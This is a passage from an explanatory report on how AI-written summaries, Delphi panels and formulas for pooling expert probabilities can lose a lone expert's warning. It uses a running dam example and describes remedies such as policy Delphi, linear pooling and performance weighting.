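The first four rounds choose statements that represent the dam's supporters and the people worried about the fault. The last statement has to represent both the 19 farmers and the hydrologist. The hydrologist would rate a statement about farming 0, so the procedure chooses a vague call for further study, which all 20 rate 3.

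If the slate had left out the fault, the 20 people worried about it could have objected, because they would all give a statement about it a 6 and none of them would rate anything on the slate that highly. An objection takes 20 people, so the 19 farmers can't object to losing their statement. The hydrologist can't object on her own either, and nothing on the slate mentions her estimate.

Even for a group of 20, the protection is weaker than it sounds. The last condition requires every member to be worse off, so a single satisfied member defeats the objection. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same weakness in a simpler version of the guarantee, which they applied to ranking online comments, but note that common algorithms don't produce such perverse results in practice. When they ranked comments about campus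 protests, adding the guarantee let more people see a comment they approved of without reducing other measures of the conversation's quality.

Fish and colleagues tried their procedure on abortion policy. They generated five statements from the answers of 100 US residents and asked 100 others to rate them. Of the raters, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally," compared with 78 when GPT-4o wrote five statements itself. The researchers then looked for the largest group that would have preferred one of GPT-4o's statements. They found five people, who gave top marks to a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases. The slate passed this check because the group was far smaller than the 20 needed to fail it, although none of the slate's statements suited those five people as well.

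### What it would take to protect one person

A slate needs at least $n/m$ statements to guarantee a place to any group of $m$ people out of $n$. Protecting a group of 20 among 10,000 residents takes 500 statements. Protecting the hydrologist among 100 residents takes 100, so the town could publish every comment instead. The ten-member panel needs only ten, so it can protect its lone expert without an AI system by printing everyone's estimate.

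Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everybody but mislead readers about the balance of opinion, so their guarantee reserves nine tenths of the words for the nine. The remaining tenth can be enough for a lone dissenter. In a 200-word report from the ten-member panel, the lone expert would get 20 words, enough for her estimate of 20% and a short reason. The hydrologist, as one of 100 residents, would get only two words in a report of the same length.

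### Simpler remedies

An organizer who doesn't need a formal guarantee could sort the comments into clusters and give each cluster a share of the summary. Boehmer and colleagues tested this on three sets of drug reviews and one set of comments about improving a city in Kentucky. GPT-4o predicted how well each person's assigned statement would suit them, on a scale from 1 to 6. The cluster approach averaged between 2.8 and 3.3, and beat a plain request for a proportional summary on three of the four datasets. The researchers' own method scored higher than both, at 3.4 to 3.9. No real participants rated the results, so the ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact scores.

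Organizers can also choose a varied sample of comments before a model summarizes them. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) compared samples chosen to cover the main topics with random ones. With 20 Amazon reviews, the chosen samples scored 0.70–0.72 out of 1 for matching the topics in the full set, against 0.65 for random samples. This helps with topics that many people raise, but a warning that appears once in thousands of comments has little chance of being included in the sample.

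*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several rules for picking a few comments, in participants' own words, from discussions about protest in the US. On contested questions, picking the most popular comments represented people no better than picking at random. Bridging did better, and the rules based on justified representation usually did best when only two or three comments could be picked. The researchers note that those rules can still ignore a novel opinion that hardly anyone supports.

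They also tested a rule that aims to cover the full range of opinion regardless of popularity. It could still miss a lone warning, because it measures the difference between two comments by the share of people who voted differently on them. Suppose one resident in 100 supports a warning about the dam and a different one supports a complaint about parking. Only two people voted differently on these comments, so by this measure the comments are 98% alike, and a slate that includes the complaint counts as almost covering the warning. A rule meant to find rare warnings needs to compare what the comments say.

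Another remedy is to tally the opinions before a model summarizes them. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had a model record what film critics thought of seven aspects of a film, such as its plot and pacing. A formula then found the overall verdict that disagreed least with the critics taken together, and a model put that verdict into words. Some strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well when they weighed the reviews themselves, but others did much worse. Tallying first made the results more consistent across models. But it depends on knowing in advance what people will talk about, so the tally would have no category for an unexpected warning.

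A summary can easily include a separate section for minority views, and listing how many people hold each view addresses the concern about misleading readers. But someone still has to choose what to include, and a large consultation may contain hundreds of unusual comments. Choosing those with the most supporters would leave out the hydrologist again. US rulemaking suggests a better test, because agencies must respond to significant comments, and a comment can be significant even if only one person makes it. The experiments by Boehmer, Hafid, Aghaebe and their colleagues all concern how to choose or merge opinions, and none tested whether a minority section changes what officials decide.

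Links from each sentence of a summary to the original comments let readers check what the summary includes, but not what it omits, because no sentence links to a comment that the summary ignored. To find omissions, officials would need a list of the comments that no sentence cites. A tool like DeliberationJudge could help sort that list by flagging the opinions that the summary represents worst, for a person to read. It would be a rough filter, especially on a new topic, but a false alarm would only mean that someone reads an extra comment.

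For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a different check, in which participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the AI-generated slate. The organizers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a large enough group with grounds to object. This would catch a model that had mishandled the 20 people worried about the fault. The hydrologist could also submit her estimate, but it could not block the slate with only one supporter.

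## Why do Delphi panels converge, and which variants keep disagreement?

Printing everyone's estimate can protect the lone expert on the ten-member panel only if she still holds hers when the report is printed, and expert panels often revise their answers several times before then. The best-known way of organizing these revisions is the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey, Nicholas Rescher and others developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, early in the Cold War. They needed estimates on questions with little hard data, such as the likelihood of enemy attacks, and they distrusted committees. Helmer and Rescher thought that people in meetings cling to opinions they have already voiced and drift toward the majority view, so they proposed replacing the meeting with a series of questionnaires.

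### The classic procedure

A facilitator recruits experts, who answer privately and never learn who gave which answer. Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* describes the classic version, which begins with an open-ended questionnaire about which issues matter. The facilitator turns the replies into questions with numerical answers, which the experts answer in the second round. Everyone then receives the median (the middle answer) and the upper and lower quartiles (which enclose the middle half of the answers), and can revise their own answers in the next round. The facilitator may ask anyone outside the quartiles to explain why they disagree with the majority, and shares the explanations anonymously with the panel. The rounds stop when the answers settle down, and the final mean or median becomes the panel's judgment. Many studies leave out the open-ended first round, and many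 never ask for reasons.

In a Delphi panel, a lone dissenting expert doesn't have to face her colleagues, and someone asks for her reasons. This seems kind to outliers, but she also learns in every round exactly how far she is from everyone else.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, propose a simple model of how far people move. In a group of $n$ people whose median answer is $m$, someone whose first estimate was $e_1$ revises it to

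$$e_2=\frac{c}{n}\,e_1+\frac{n-c}{n}\,m$$

where $c$ is the number of other members who, in that person's opinion, did worse on the question. Suppose the lone expert thinks she did better than five of her nine colleagues. She then gives half the weight to her own estimate and half to the median. The model covers a single revision, but repeating it suggests what several rounds could do:

| Round of estimates | Lone expert | Median | Mean |
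|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Second | 10.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Third | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The nine colleagues never move because they are already at the median. By the third round, the mean has fallen below the 1% precaution threshold, although nobody in this model has heard an argument. If she were sure that all nine had done worse than her, the same fall would take eight revisions.

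If the panel reports the median, her estimate makes no difference from the start. Both quartiles are 0.1% as well, so a standard Delphi chart would show perfect agreement even if she never changed her answer. (The choice between mean and median belongs to the wider question of how to combine probabilities.)

### Better reasons or a bigger majority?

Panelists who converge may be learning from each other's reasons, or they may be conforming to the group's average. Rowe and Wright tried to separate the two in an experiment in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Some participants received the group's averages, some received other people's reasons without averages, and some answered again with no feedback. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but they improved the most because their changes tended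 to be toward the truth. Participants in the other two conditions made larger changes that didn't tend to improve their accuracy.

Later results are more mixed. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), by Rowe, Wright and McColl, examined the roles of majority influence, expertise and confidence. According to Gürçay and colleagues, the study found that averages and arguments both improved accuracy compared with no feedback. So the group's position can be useful too.

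In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) studied people forecasting Australian rules football to see whether Delphi improves accuracy or simply induces consensus. They found support for the idea that less confident forecasters are more likely to change their minds. That would improve accuracy if confident people knew more, but the link between confidence and accuracy is often weak. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, also warn that panelists may treat confidence as a mark of status.

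*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports a more controlled test with 252 people recruited online. Each participant answered ten yes/no questions about upcoming events, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and gave a reason and a confidence level for each answer. They then saw 6 to 18 answers with reasons, supposedly from earlier participants, and could revise their own. The experimenters always chose these answers so that two thirds disagreed with the participant.

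Even so, participants changed at most just over one in ten of their answers. Changes for the better roughly balanced changes for the worse. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but in this study low confidence made no difference.

The lack of improvement is more telling than it first appears, because all participants faced a majority that disagreed with them, whether they were right or wrong. The majority's size was therefore no guide to the truth. Only the reasons could have improved the answers, and on balance they didn't. However, the participants were members of the public exchanging short written reasons, and their yes/no answers couldn't shift partway. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions usually shift much more in real Delphi surveys, where most questions use finer scales.

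*Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) describes a further problem with yes/no questions. When people share only their votes, those in the majority have little reason to switch, so the majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. Votes and estimates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the ten-member panel votes on whether the risk exceeds 1%, and the lone expert loses nine to one. After some discussion she drops to 0.9%, while her colleagues are partly persuaded and rise to 0.5%. The vote, now unanimous, looks like a defeat for her warning, although the median estimate has risen fivefold.

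Panelists' own explanations for changing their answers are also mixed. In three Delphi surveys examined by Fish (2020) (not the Fish of *Generative Social Choice*), participants gave 2,298 reasons for changing their scores. Roughly a fifth of the reasons involved having time to reflect. About another fifth involved considering other people's perspectives, mostly after seeing other participants' scores. These self-reports may understate social influence, since the subjects who yielded to the majority in Asch's experiment all underestimated how often they had done so.

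### Does convergence bring accuracy?

Delphi panels do fairly well on ordinary questions. Rowe and Wright counted seven comparisons with traditional groups, in which Delphi did better in five, worse in one and tied in one. Against simple averages of answers from people working separately, it did better in twelve comparisons, worse in two and tied in two.

In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) had 227 people answer ten factual questions with percentage answers. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. It was also more accurate than averaging people's initial estimates.

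Estimates can also become more accurate as they converge. Gürçay and colleagues asked students 16 questions, such as what share of US deaths heart disease causes. Some students worked in groups of eight to ten, where they saw each other's estimates and discussed them online for 90 seconds. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, and closer together on more than 80%. Students who answered twice on their own didn't improve.

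This record is much harder to interpret for rare catastrophes, because researchers have mostly tested Delphi on students and on questions whose answers they could look up. Rowe and Wright describe one study in which computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions in their own field, and less accurate on questions outside it. A panel estimating the chance of an unprecedented event could follow either pattern.

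A good average can also hide the failure that matters most here, which is losing an outlier who is right. Suppose lone outliers are right once in 25 times, close to the figure worked out earlier for a panel of independent experts. A procedure that pulled every outlier to the median would improve the answer 24 times and ruin it once. It would have an excellent win-loss record even if the one failure were a disaster. Wright and Rowe (2011), in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that researchers need criteria besides the outcome to judge methods for medium- and long-term forecasts. One sensible addition would be whether the process preserves well-supported outliers.

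### Sackman's critique

Sackman, who also worked at RAND, examined about 150 studies in *Delphi Critique* (1975) and recommended that institutions stop using the conventional method until someone had validated it. He called its consensus "specious." He argued that telling panelists the median in effect gives them the "correct" answer, and that those who hold out know they may be putting everyone through another tedious round.

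Sackman compared the Delphi process to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. A point of light in a completely dark room appears to drift, and people who report aloud how far it has moved soon converge on a common figure, even though it hasn't moved. Sackman pointed out that Delphi panels also converge most after the first feedback and finish within three or four rounds.

He also cites a 1938 study in which 246 people predicted the following year's membership of the US Communist Party. With no information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. After the experimenter showed them past membership figures inflated fivefold, that range narrowed to 160,000 to 180,000. The true membership was around 35,000, so a narrow range doesn't mean that anyone knows the answer. The comparison with Delphi is a little unfair, though, because supposedly factual figures are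 a better reason to change an estimate than a summary of other people's guesses.

Sackman's most useful complaint is that many Delphi studies require only outliers to justify their answers, so the easiest way to avoid writing an explanation is to move toward the middle. He wanted the method to do the reverse, "prodding conformers and rewarding outliers." He also disliked anonymity because it means no one answers for the result. Anonymity lets a lone expert give a warning without embarrassment, but it also means nobody can later ask the other panelists why they dismissed her.

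Defenders of Delphi accept much of this criticism. Rowe and Wright argue that many disappointing experiments tested a simplified Delphi that fed back averages without arguments. They recommend collecting reasons from every panelist, which would make the nine explain their 0.1%, and say that extra rounds are a mistake when people have fundamental grounds for disagreeing. Bolger and Wright acknowledge that pressure to agree can reduce accuracy when a minority opinion is valid. They recommend feeding back detailed reasoning and making panelists evaluate it properly. The 1996 experiment supports them, but the 2023 experiment suggests that attaching a short reason to each answer isn't enough.

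Better feedback also doesn't determine what the report includes. Rowe and Wright suggest using the median or a mean that excludes extreme values, because outliers distort ordinary means. This is sensible advice on most questions, but following it on the ten-member panel would leave the warning out, however good the reasons behind it.

Publishing the first round of estimates alongside the last would be a simple safeguard. Sackman noted that few investigators did so, and suspected that the spread embarrassed them. In one study of future home information services, panelists' first estimates of the average value of a transaction ranged from one cent to $100. In the case of the lone expert, an official could see that someone started at 20% before the panel's estimates narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.6%, and could ask what changed her mind.

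### Variants that keep disagreement

In Murray Turoff's policy Delphi, the facilitator looks for the main opposing positions on a policy and the arguments for each, and the panel doesn't have to agree on a forecast. Panelists typically rate an item's probability, feasibility and desirability separately, and they can add arguments for and against it.

Suppose the ten-member panel uses this method to advise on the precaution. In the first round, the lone expert writes that her colleagues treat two safety systems as independent, although both run on the same power supply. In the second round, everyone rates the options. Nine members still put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, but four of them rate the precaution as desirable anyway, because it is cheap and they aren't sure of their estimate. In the third round, two members reply that a backup generator solves the power problem, and the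 lone expert answers that nobody has tested it under full load.

The final report gives both estimates, the dispute about the generator and the support for the precaution. A classic Delphi might also have circulated her argument, but it would have reported a median of 0.1%. With the policy Delphi, officials still have to decide how much weight her estimate deserves, but they also have something to check.

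*Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds* (Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori, 2016) examined a real exercise on agriculture and forestry policy and found that the majority's position still prompted panelists to change their minds when the feedback included arguments as well as numbers. Panelists who responded to the arguments in extreme terms tended to keep their positions. On agricultural policy, interest-group representatives were less likely than other panelists to change their minds. People who keep their position through several rounds may therefore have more at stake rather than better evidence, and a variant that preserves all disagreement left at the end will preserve some lobbying.

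Osmo Kuusi's argument Delphi prioritizes finding relevant arguments over producing final figures. Like bridging, it works better for a checkable fact, such as the old survey of the dam site, than for an outlying probability. A report could include the point about the shared power supply but leave out her 20% estimate, and officials then couldn't tell whether she meant a serious danger or a minor flaw.

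In Petri Tapio's disaggregative policy Delphi, panelists say which future they think is probable and, separately, which they would prefer. After the last round, the researcher groups similar answers using cluster analysis and builds a scenario from each group. On the ten-member panel, two clusters would separate the lone expert from the other nine.

When answers are more spread out, the groups can depend on how the software measures distance. Suppose one more member puts the risk at 2%. In percentage points, that is much closer to 0.1% than to 20%, so the software puts this person in the "negligible risk" group. By ratio, 2% is closer to 20% (a factor of 10) than to 0.1% (a factor of 20), so the same person joins the lone expert. The ratio is probably the better measure here, because a 2% risk is enough to justify the precaution.

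Dissensus-based Delphis go furthest in treating the remaining spread of opinion as the result. The facilitator stops when the panelists' positions and reasons are stable, even if they are far apart. RAND researchers noticed early on that some panels gathered around two values, like two schools of thought, instead of converging. An analyst can test for such a split, check whether it follows the panelists' employers or interests, and see whether panelists mostly predict what they would like to happen. These checks help explain why a group is divided, but they work poorly for a single outlier, because one person doesn't form a camp. A rule that declares consensus at 80% agreement would also count a panel split nine to one as settled.

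Real-time Delphi has no rounds. Panelists can enter or change answers at any time, often while looking at a live chart of everyone else's. A full chart shows a 20% minority that a median and quartiles would hide. But people who log on late see the earlier answers before giving their own, which brings back the risk of copying. Collecting a private estimate before showing the chart would solve this. Some platforms also let panelists vote arguments up, which leaves an argument with one supporter near the bottom of the list unless the facilitator intervenes. Sorting arguments by the position they support might help.

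### Handing the facilitator's work to a language model

The Habermas Machine resembles a Delphi panel run by language models, except that members respond to a draft statement instead of a median. Members with minority views gained influence after the group critiqued the draft, which fits the view that collecting reasons matters.

A facilitator could also use a model only to merge the panelists' written reasons. That would save a lot of reading, but the summary could underrepresent unusual opinions, as the summaries in the DeliberationBank study did. In a Delphi, this effect might grow over the rounds, because each summary influences what panelists write next. With ten panelists, the facilitator can avoid this by sending out the original reasons in full.

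There is less evidence for the variants than for Delphi, and the evidence for Delphi is not strong either. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* states that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions. The feedback experiments measured accuracy, and Makkonen and colleagues measured who changed their minds, but none tested whether preserving disagreement leads to better decisions. A direct test would give similar panels the same scattered evidence of a danger, run some as classic Delphis and others as policy Delphis, and see which reports led officials to buy a precaution against it. It would also need panels whose outlier was wrong, to count how often officials bought a precaution they didn't need.

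## Should experts' probabilities be combined by formula or by discussion?

Even if a report records the lone expert's 20%, officials still have to make one decision from ten estimates. They can get a single figure by pooling, which means combining the estimates with a fixed formula, or by behavioral aggregation, in which the experts discuss their estimates until they agree on one. Either approach can lose a warning, but with a formula anyone can work out in advance when that will happen.

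### Four formulas

The linear pool is a weighted average. If expert $i$ gives an event the probability $p_i$ and has weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The logarithmic pool averages log odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. For a yes/no event the formula is

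$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The other two formulas are the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme estimates (here the highest and the lowest) and averages the rest. With equal weights, the ten-member panel's estimates give these results:

| Formula | Pooled estimate | Above the 1% threshold? | Experts who must say 20% to pass 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.1% | Yes | 1 |
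| Trimmed mean | 0.1% | No | 2 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.17% | No | 5 |
| Median | 0.1% | No | 5 |

The logarithmic pool gives the lone expert only a little influence. Her odds are about 250 times those of her colleagues, but because she has a tenth of the weight, she multiplies the pooled odds by only about 1.7, the tenth root of 250. Even if she were 99% sure of the catastrophe, the pooled probability would be only 0.3%.

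On ordinary questions, the choice of formula matters much less. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) imagine a meteorologist whose three weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The linear pool gives 35% and the logarithmic pool about 31%, and a governor would probably make the same decision with either.

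The linear pool also has weaknesses. The lone expert's estimate accounts for 2.0 of the 2.1 percentage points, so the result is little more than her number divided by ten. If her colleagues stay at 0.1%, she can trigger the precaution by reporting anything above 9.1%, whether or not she believes it. The pool also protects her view only when the panel is small. In a panel of 23, with the other 22 members at 0.1%, the average falls below 1%.

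### New evidence, merged events and zeros

Each pool is consistent in a way that the other isn't. The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether officials pool the experts' old estimates and then update, or ask each expert to update and then pool. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Suppose a near-miss occurs, and all ten experts agree that it is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The logarithmic pool gives 1.7% in either order, while the linear pool gives 17.6% if officials pool first and 8.0% if the experts update first.

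The order matters here only because the experts' weights stayed fixed after the near-miss, which is also evidence about the experts themselves. The lone expert had less reason than her colleagues to be surprised by it, so her weight should rise from 10% to about 24%. Both orders then give 17.6%. A panel that uses the linear pool needs to revise its weights as evidence comes in, and it can easily forget to do so.

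The linear pool is more consistent than the logarithmic pool when events are merged. Suppose either a fire or a flood could start the catastrophe. The nine put 0.09% on fire and 0.01% on flood, while the lone expert puts 1% on fire and 19% on flood. The linear pool gives a total of 2.1% whether officials pool the two causes separately or together. With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. Pooling fire, flood and neither this way gives a total risk of 0.14%, compared with 0.17% when the two causes are combined, even though the experts' probabilities are the same in both cases.

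Neyman and Roughgarden cite a proof that, with more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only method that keeps any estimate all the experts share and also calculates an event's probability only from their probabilities for that event. The logarithmic pool also keeps shared estimates, but its probability for an event depends on how the experts divide the remaining probability among the other outcomes.

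Zeros cause a bigger problem, because if one expert gives an event a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the others think. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) points out that the pool can therefore exclude much of what most of the experts consider possible. If two experts' ranges don't overlap, the pool gives every value a probability of zero. On the ten-member panel, suppose the nine think only a fire could cause the catastrophe, and the lone expert thinks only a flood could. All ten believe a catastrophe is possible, but the pool over the separate causes puts the risk at zero.

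A ban on zeros helps less than it might seem to. If one of the nine lowers an estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion, the panel's logarithmic pool drops from 0.17% to 0.04%, while the linear pool barely moves. (A lone reassuring expert could use the same veto against nine colleagues who are worried.)

The better pool depends partly on why the experts disagree. Neyman and Roughgarden note that the logarithmic pool can be read as averaging the experts' evidence, which makes sense if each has a different part of it. But the ten panel members may disagree because one side misunderstands the danger. In that case, officials should multiply each estimate by the chance that its author is right and add the results, which is what the linear pool does. Equal weights give the lone expert a 10% chance of being right. That is between the 4% worked out earlier for an outlier among independent experts and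 the 31% for one whose colleagues had mostly copied each other.

The linear pool also fits the decision better. The expected loss from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability, so a linear pool of the experts' probabilities gives the average of the losses they expect. The other three formulas discard most or all of the loss the lone expert expects, and that loss is the main reason to consider the precaution.

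### Averaging ranges

Many panels estimate a quantity instead of the chance of a single event, and each expert gives a range. Suppose that before building its 10-meter-high dam, the town asks the hydrologist and nine colleagues how high the worst flood of the next century will reach. Each colleague is 90% sure it will reach between 4 and 6 meters, while the hydrologist is 90% sure it will reach between 14 and 16 meters.

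An analyst might average the ten lower limits and the ten upper limits. This gives a range of 5 to 7 meters and almost no chance that water will go over the dam. If the analyst instead uses the linear pool, which averages the probabilities that the experts give to each height, the chance is roughly 10%.

The limits of a range are quantiles, the values that a quantity has a given chance of staying below. Averaging the experts' quantiles also averages the widths of their ranges, so disagreement about how high the flood will peak moves the middle of the combined range but never widens it. Averaging the distributions keeps that disagreement, because the hydrologist's 14 to 16 meters remains as a small second hump far out in the tail.

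Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that averaging quantiles is equivalent to taking a harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities at matching points. Harmonic means stay close to the smallest number, so the harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 studies, averaging quantiles gave results so overconfident that a standard statistical test would reject the hypothesis that they were accurate.

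Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake." The practice makes even single best guesses less accurate. Across 49 studies, the median of the averaged distributions was 29% closer to the truth than the average of the experts' medians.

Williams and colleagues had three neurologists estimate how well a new diagnostic test would work, and the equal-weight average of their distributions had two peaks for some quantities. In one case, accuracy of about 80% or nearly 100% looked likely but 90% didn't. The researchers object that no single expert would plausibly believe this, but acknowledge that a decision maker could use such a curve to allow for experts who can't agree. The second peak is useful to anyone trying to preserve a minority view.

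### Weighting experts by their test results

Equal weighting gives every expert the same influence, however much each one knows. Officials could instead weight experts by how often others cite them, or let the experts vote on whose opinion should count most. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao et al., 2022) mentions complaints that these methods often exclude people from industry and produce inaccurate results. A vote would also probably give a lone dissenter little weight.

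The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the 1980s, tests experts on perhaps ten questions from their field. The experts can't look up the answers, but the analysts know them or will soon learn them. For each question, an expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things happen, the truth will fall into the four ranges about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

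The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this bad through luck. With $q$ questions, it is approximately

$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2q\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the expected share of true answers in range $j$, $s_j$ is the actual share, and $\chi^2_3$ is a standard distribution for measuring such mismatches. The information score $K$ is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with a flat spread over all the plausible values. An expert's weight is proportional to $C\times K$, except that anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets no weight. The analysts set the cutoff where the combined distribution scores best on the test questions.

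Suppose a careful expert answers ten questions, and two of the true answers fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, one on each side. The other eight are split evenly above and below the expert's medians, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. An overconfident colleague's ranges miss six of the ten answers, three on each side, and the other four are also split evenly, which gives a score of 0.002. Even if the colleague's information score is twice as high, the careful expert gets over 99% of their combined weight before the analysts apply any cutoff.

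Differences this large are normal, so the method often silences most of a panel. Cooke and colleagues report that the best and worst calibration scores in a study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that only 133 of 516 experts passed a conventional test of calibration. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best-scoring combination was just the best single expert. (On a 2018 panel about ice sheets, 12 of the 20 experts got no weight in any of 560 trial runs.)

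On the ten-member panel, the model could therefore produce anything from 0.1%, if the lone expert fails the test and her estimate is ignored, to 20%, if she is the only one to pass. The precaution is worth its cost as long as her weight stays above the 4.5% worked out earlier. Without a cutoff, her weight would be above that threshold even if her score were half that of each colleague, so she could do worse than everyone else and still affect the decision.

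The test can also exclude someone for a reason that has little to do with the main question. Williams and colleagues gave their three neurologists ten test questions, six asking for percentages and four asking for a number of people out of 100,000. One neurologist's answers to those four differed sharply from the others', and the classical model gave that person no weight. Without those four questions, the same neurologist would have had the largest weight, 0.45. The researchers suspect that the change of scale caused the problem. Experts on catastrophes often have to state probabilities well below 1%, so a panel could lose its best-informed member because that person is bad with small numbers. The excluded person's small probabilities might also really be unreliable, and ten questions are too few to tell the difference with any confidence.

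### Do performance weights work?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33, but this is weak evidence because they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

The real quantities of interest rarely become known, so the researchers set the weights using 80% of the test questions, scored both methods on the rest, and averaged the results over all possible splits. Performance weights still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, and the probability of that happening by luck is about 0.001. In a typical study, performance weights had scored about 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the original questions, measured by calibration multiplied by information, but they scored only 1.4 times as high on the held-out questions. Cooke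 and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

Earlier checks had been less favorable. Clemen left out one test question at a time in 14 studies and predicted it from the rest, and performance weights gave better forecasts in only nine. Cooke objected that leaving out one question biases the comparison. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast should be 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as good, and the combined forecast for that missing tail drops to 32%. Leaving out a head causes the opposite mistake. The objection is convincing, but it explains only why this check would understate the benefits of performance weights, not how large those benefits are.

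Cooke and his colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce only two or three such studies. So some people are reliably better at stating their uncertainty, and it makes sense to use that information.

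On held-out questions, performance weights beat equal weights because their ranges were narrower, even though their calibration was lower (0.43 against 0.54 on average across the 49 studies). This is a concern for rare catastrophes. A narrow range helps when a ministry is budgeting for next year, but it cuts off the part of the distribution that would contain a warning about an unlikely disaster. The studies don't settle whether such warnings were lost, since their test questions mostly concerned ordinary quantities. A good score on those questions also can't establish that someone is right about an event that has never happened.

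In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied the classical model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They conclude that performance weights can help but offer "no a-priori guarantee of improvement," and that decision makers have to judge whether the extra work is worthwhile. They see validation as the method's main benefit, because the test questions give a panel evidence for choosing between equal and unequal weights. A panel could reasonably run the test and then keep equal weights.

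### Agreeing on a distribution

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a widely used form of behavioral aggregation that lets experts ask a lone colleague why her estimate is so high, which combining the estimates by formula doesn't allow. The facilitator first trains the experts in probability and has them practice on a simple problem. The experts also disclose their interests, their expertise and the evidence they rely on. Each then privately gives a lowest and highest value, a median and quartiles for the quantity in question. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group, which discusses the differences and settles on a single distribution.

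Experts often can't agree on what they believe, so SHELF asks them to decide what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing all the evidence and hearing the whole discussion. This could help the lone expert on the ten-member panel. A colleague who is sure that the risk is 0.1% might still concede that an outsider would give the lone expert a 5% chance of being right. The outsider's estimate would then be 1.1%, just enough to justify the precaution.

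However, ten people decide what the observer would think, and nine of them disagree with her. Besides conformity and unshared facts, Dong and colleagues warn that strong personalities can dominate a discussion and that groups can become overconfident or more extreme. SHELF's private first estimates and its facilitator should reduce some of these problems. But the final distribution comes from the discussion, so readers again can't tell whether experts changed their views because they learned something or because they conformed.

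Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the classical model and equal weights, using the same neurologists and the same ten test questions. SHELF scored best on two of three measures of accuracy, and the classical model on the third. Discussion helped by giving the neurologists good reasons to change their estimates, which a formula could not have done. They noticed that they had misjudged the time period in two questions that everyone had overestimated. Discussion also brought the outlying expert closer to the others on the four questions with the unusual scale.

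This test had only three experts, and they answered the questions for the second time in the SHELF session, so some of the gain may have come from having another look. SHELF's distributions also tended to be narrower than those of the other two methods. The researchers say this could mean that the group was either less uncertain or overconfident.

### Discussing first and pooling afterwards

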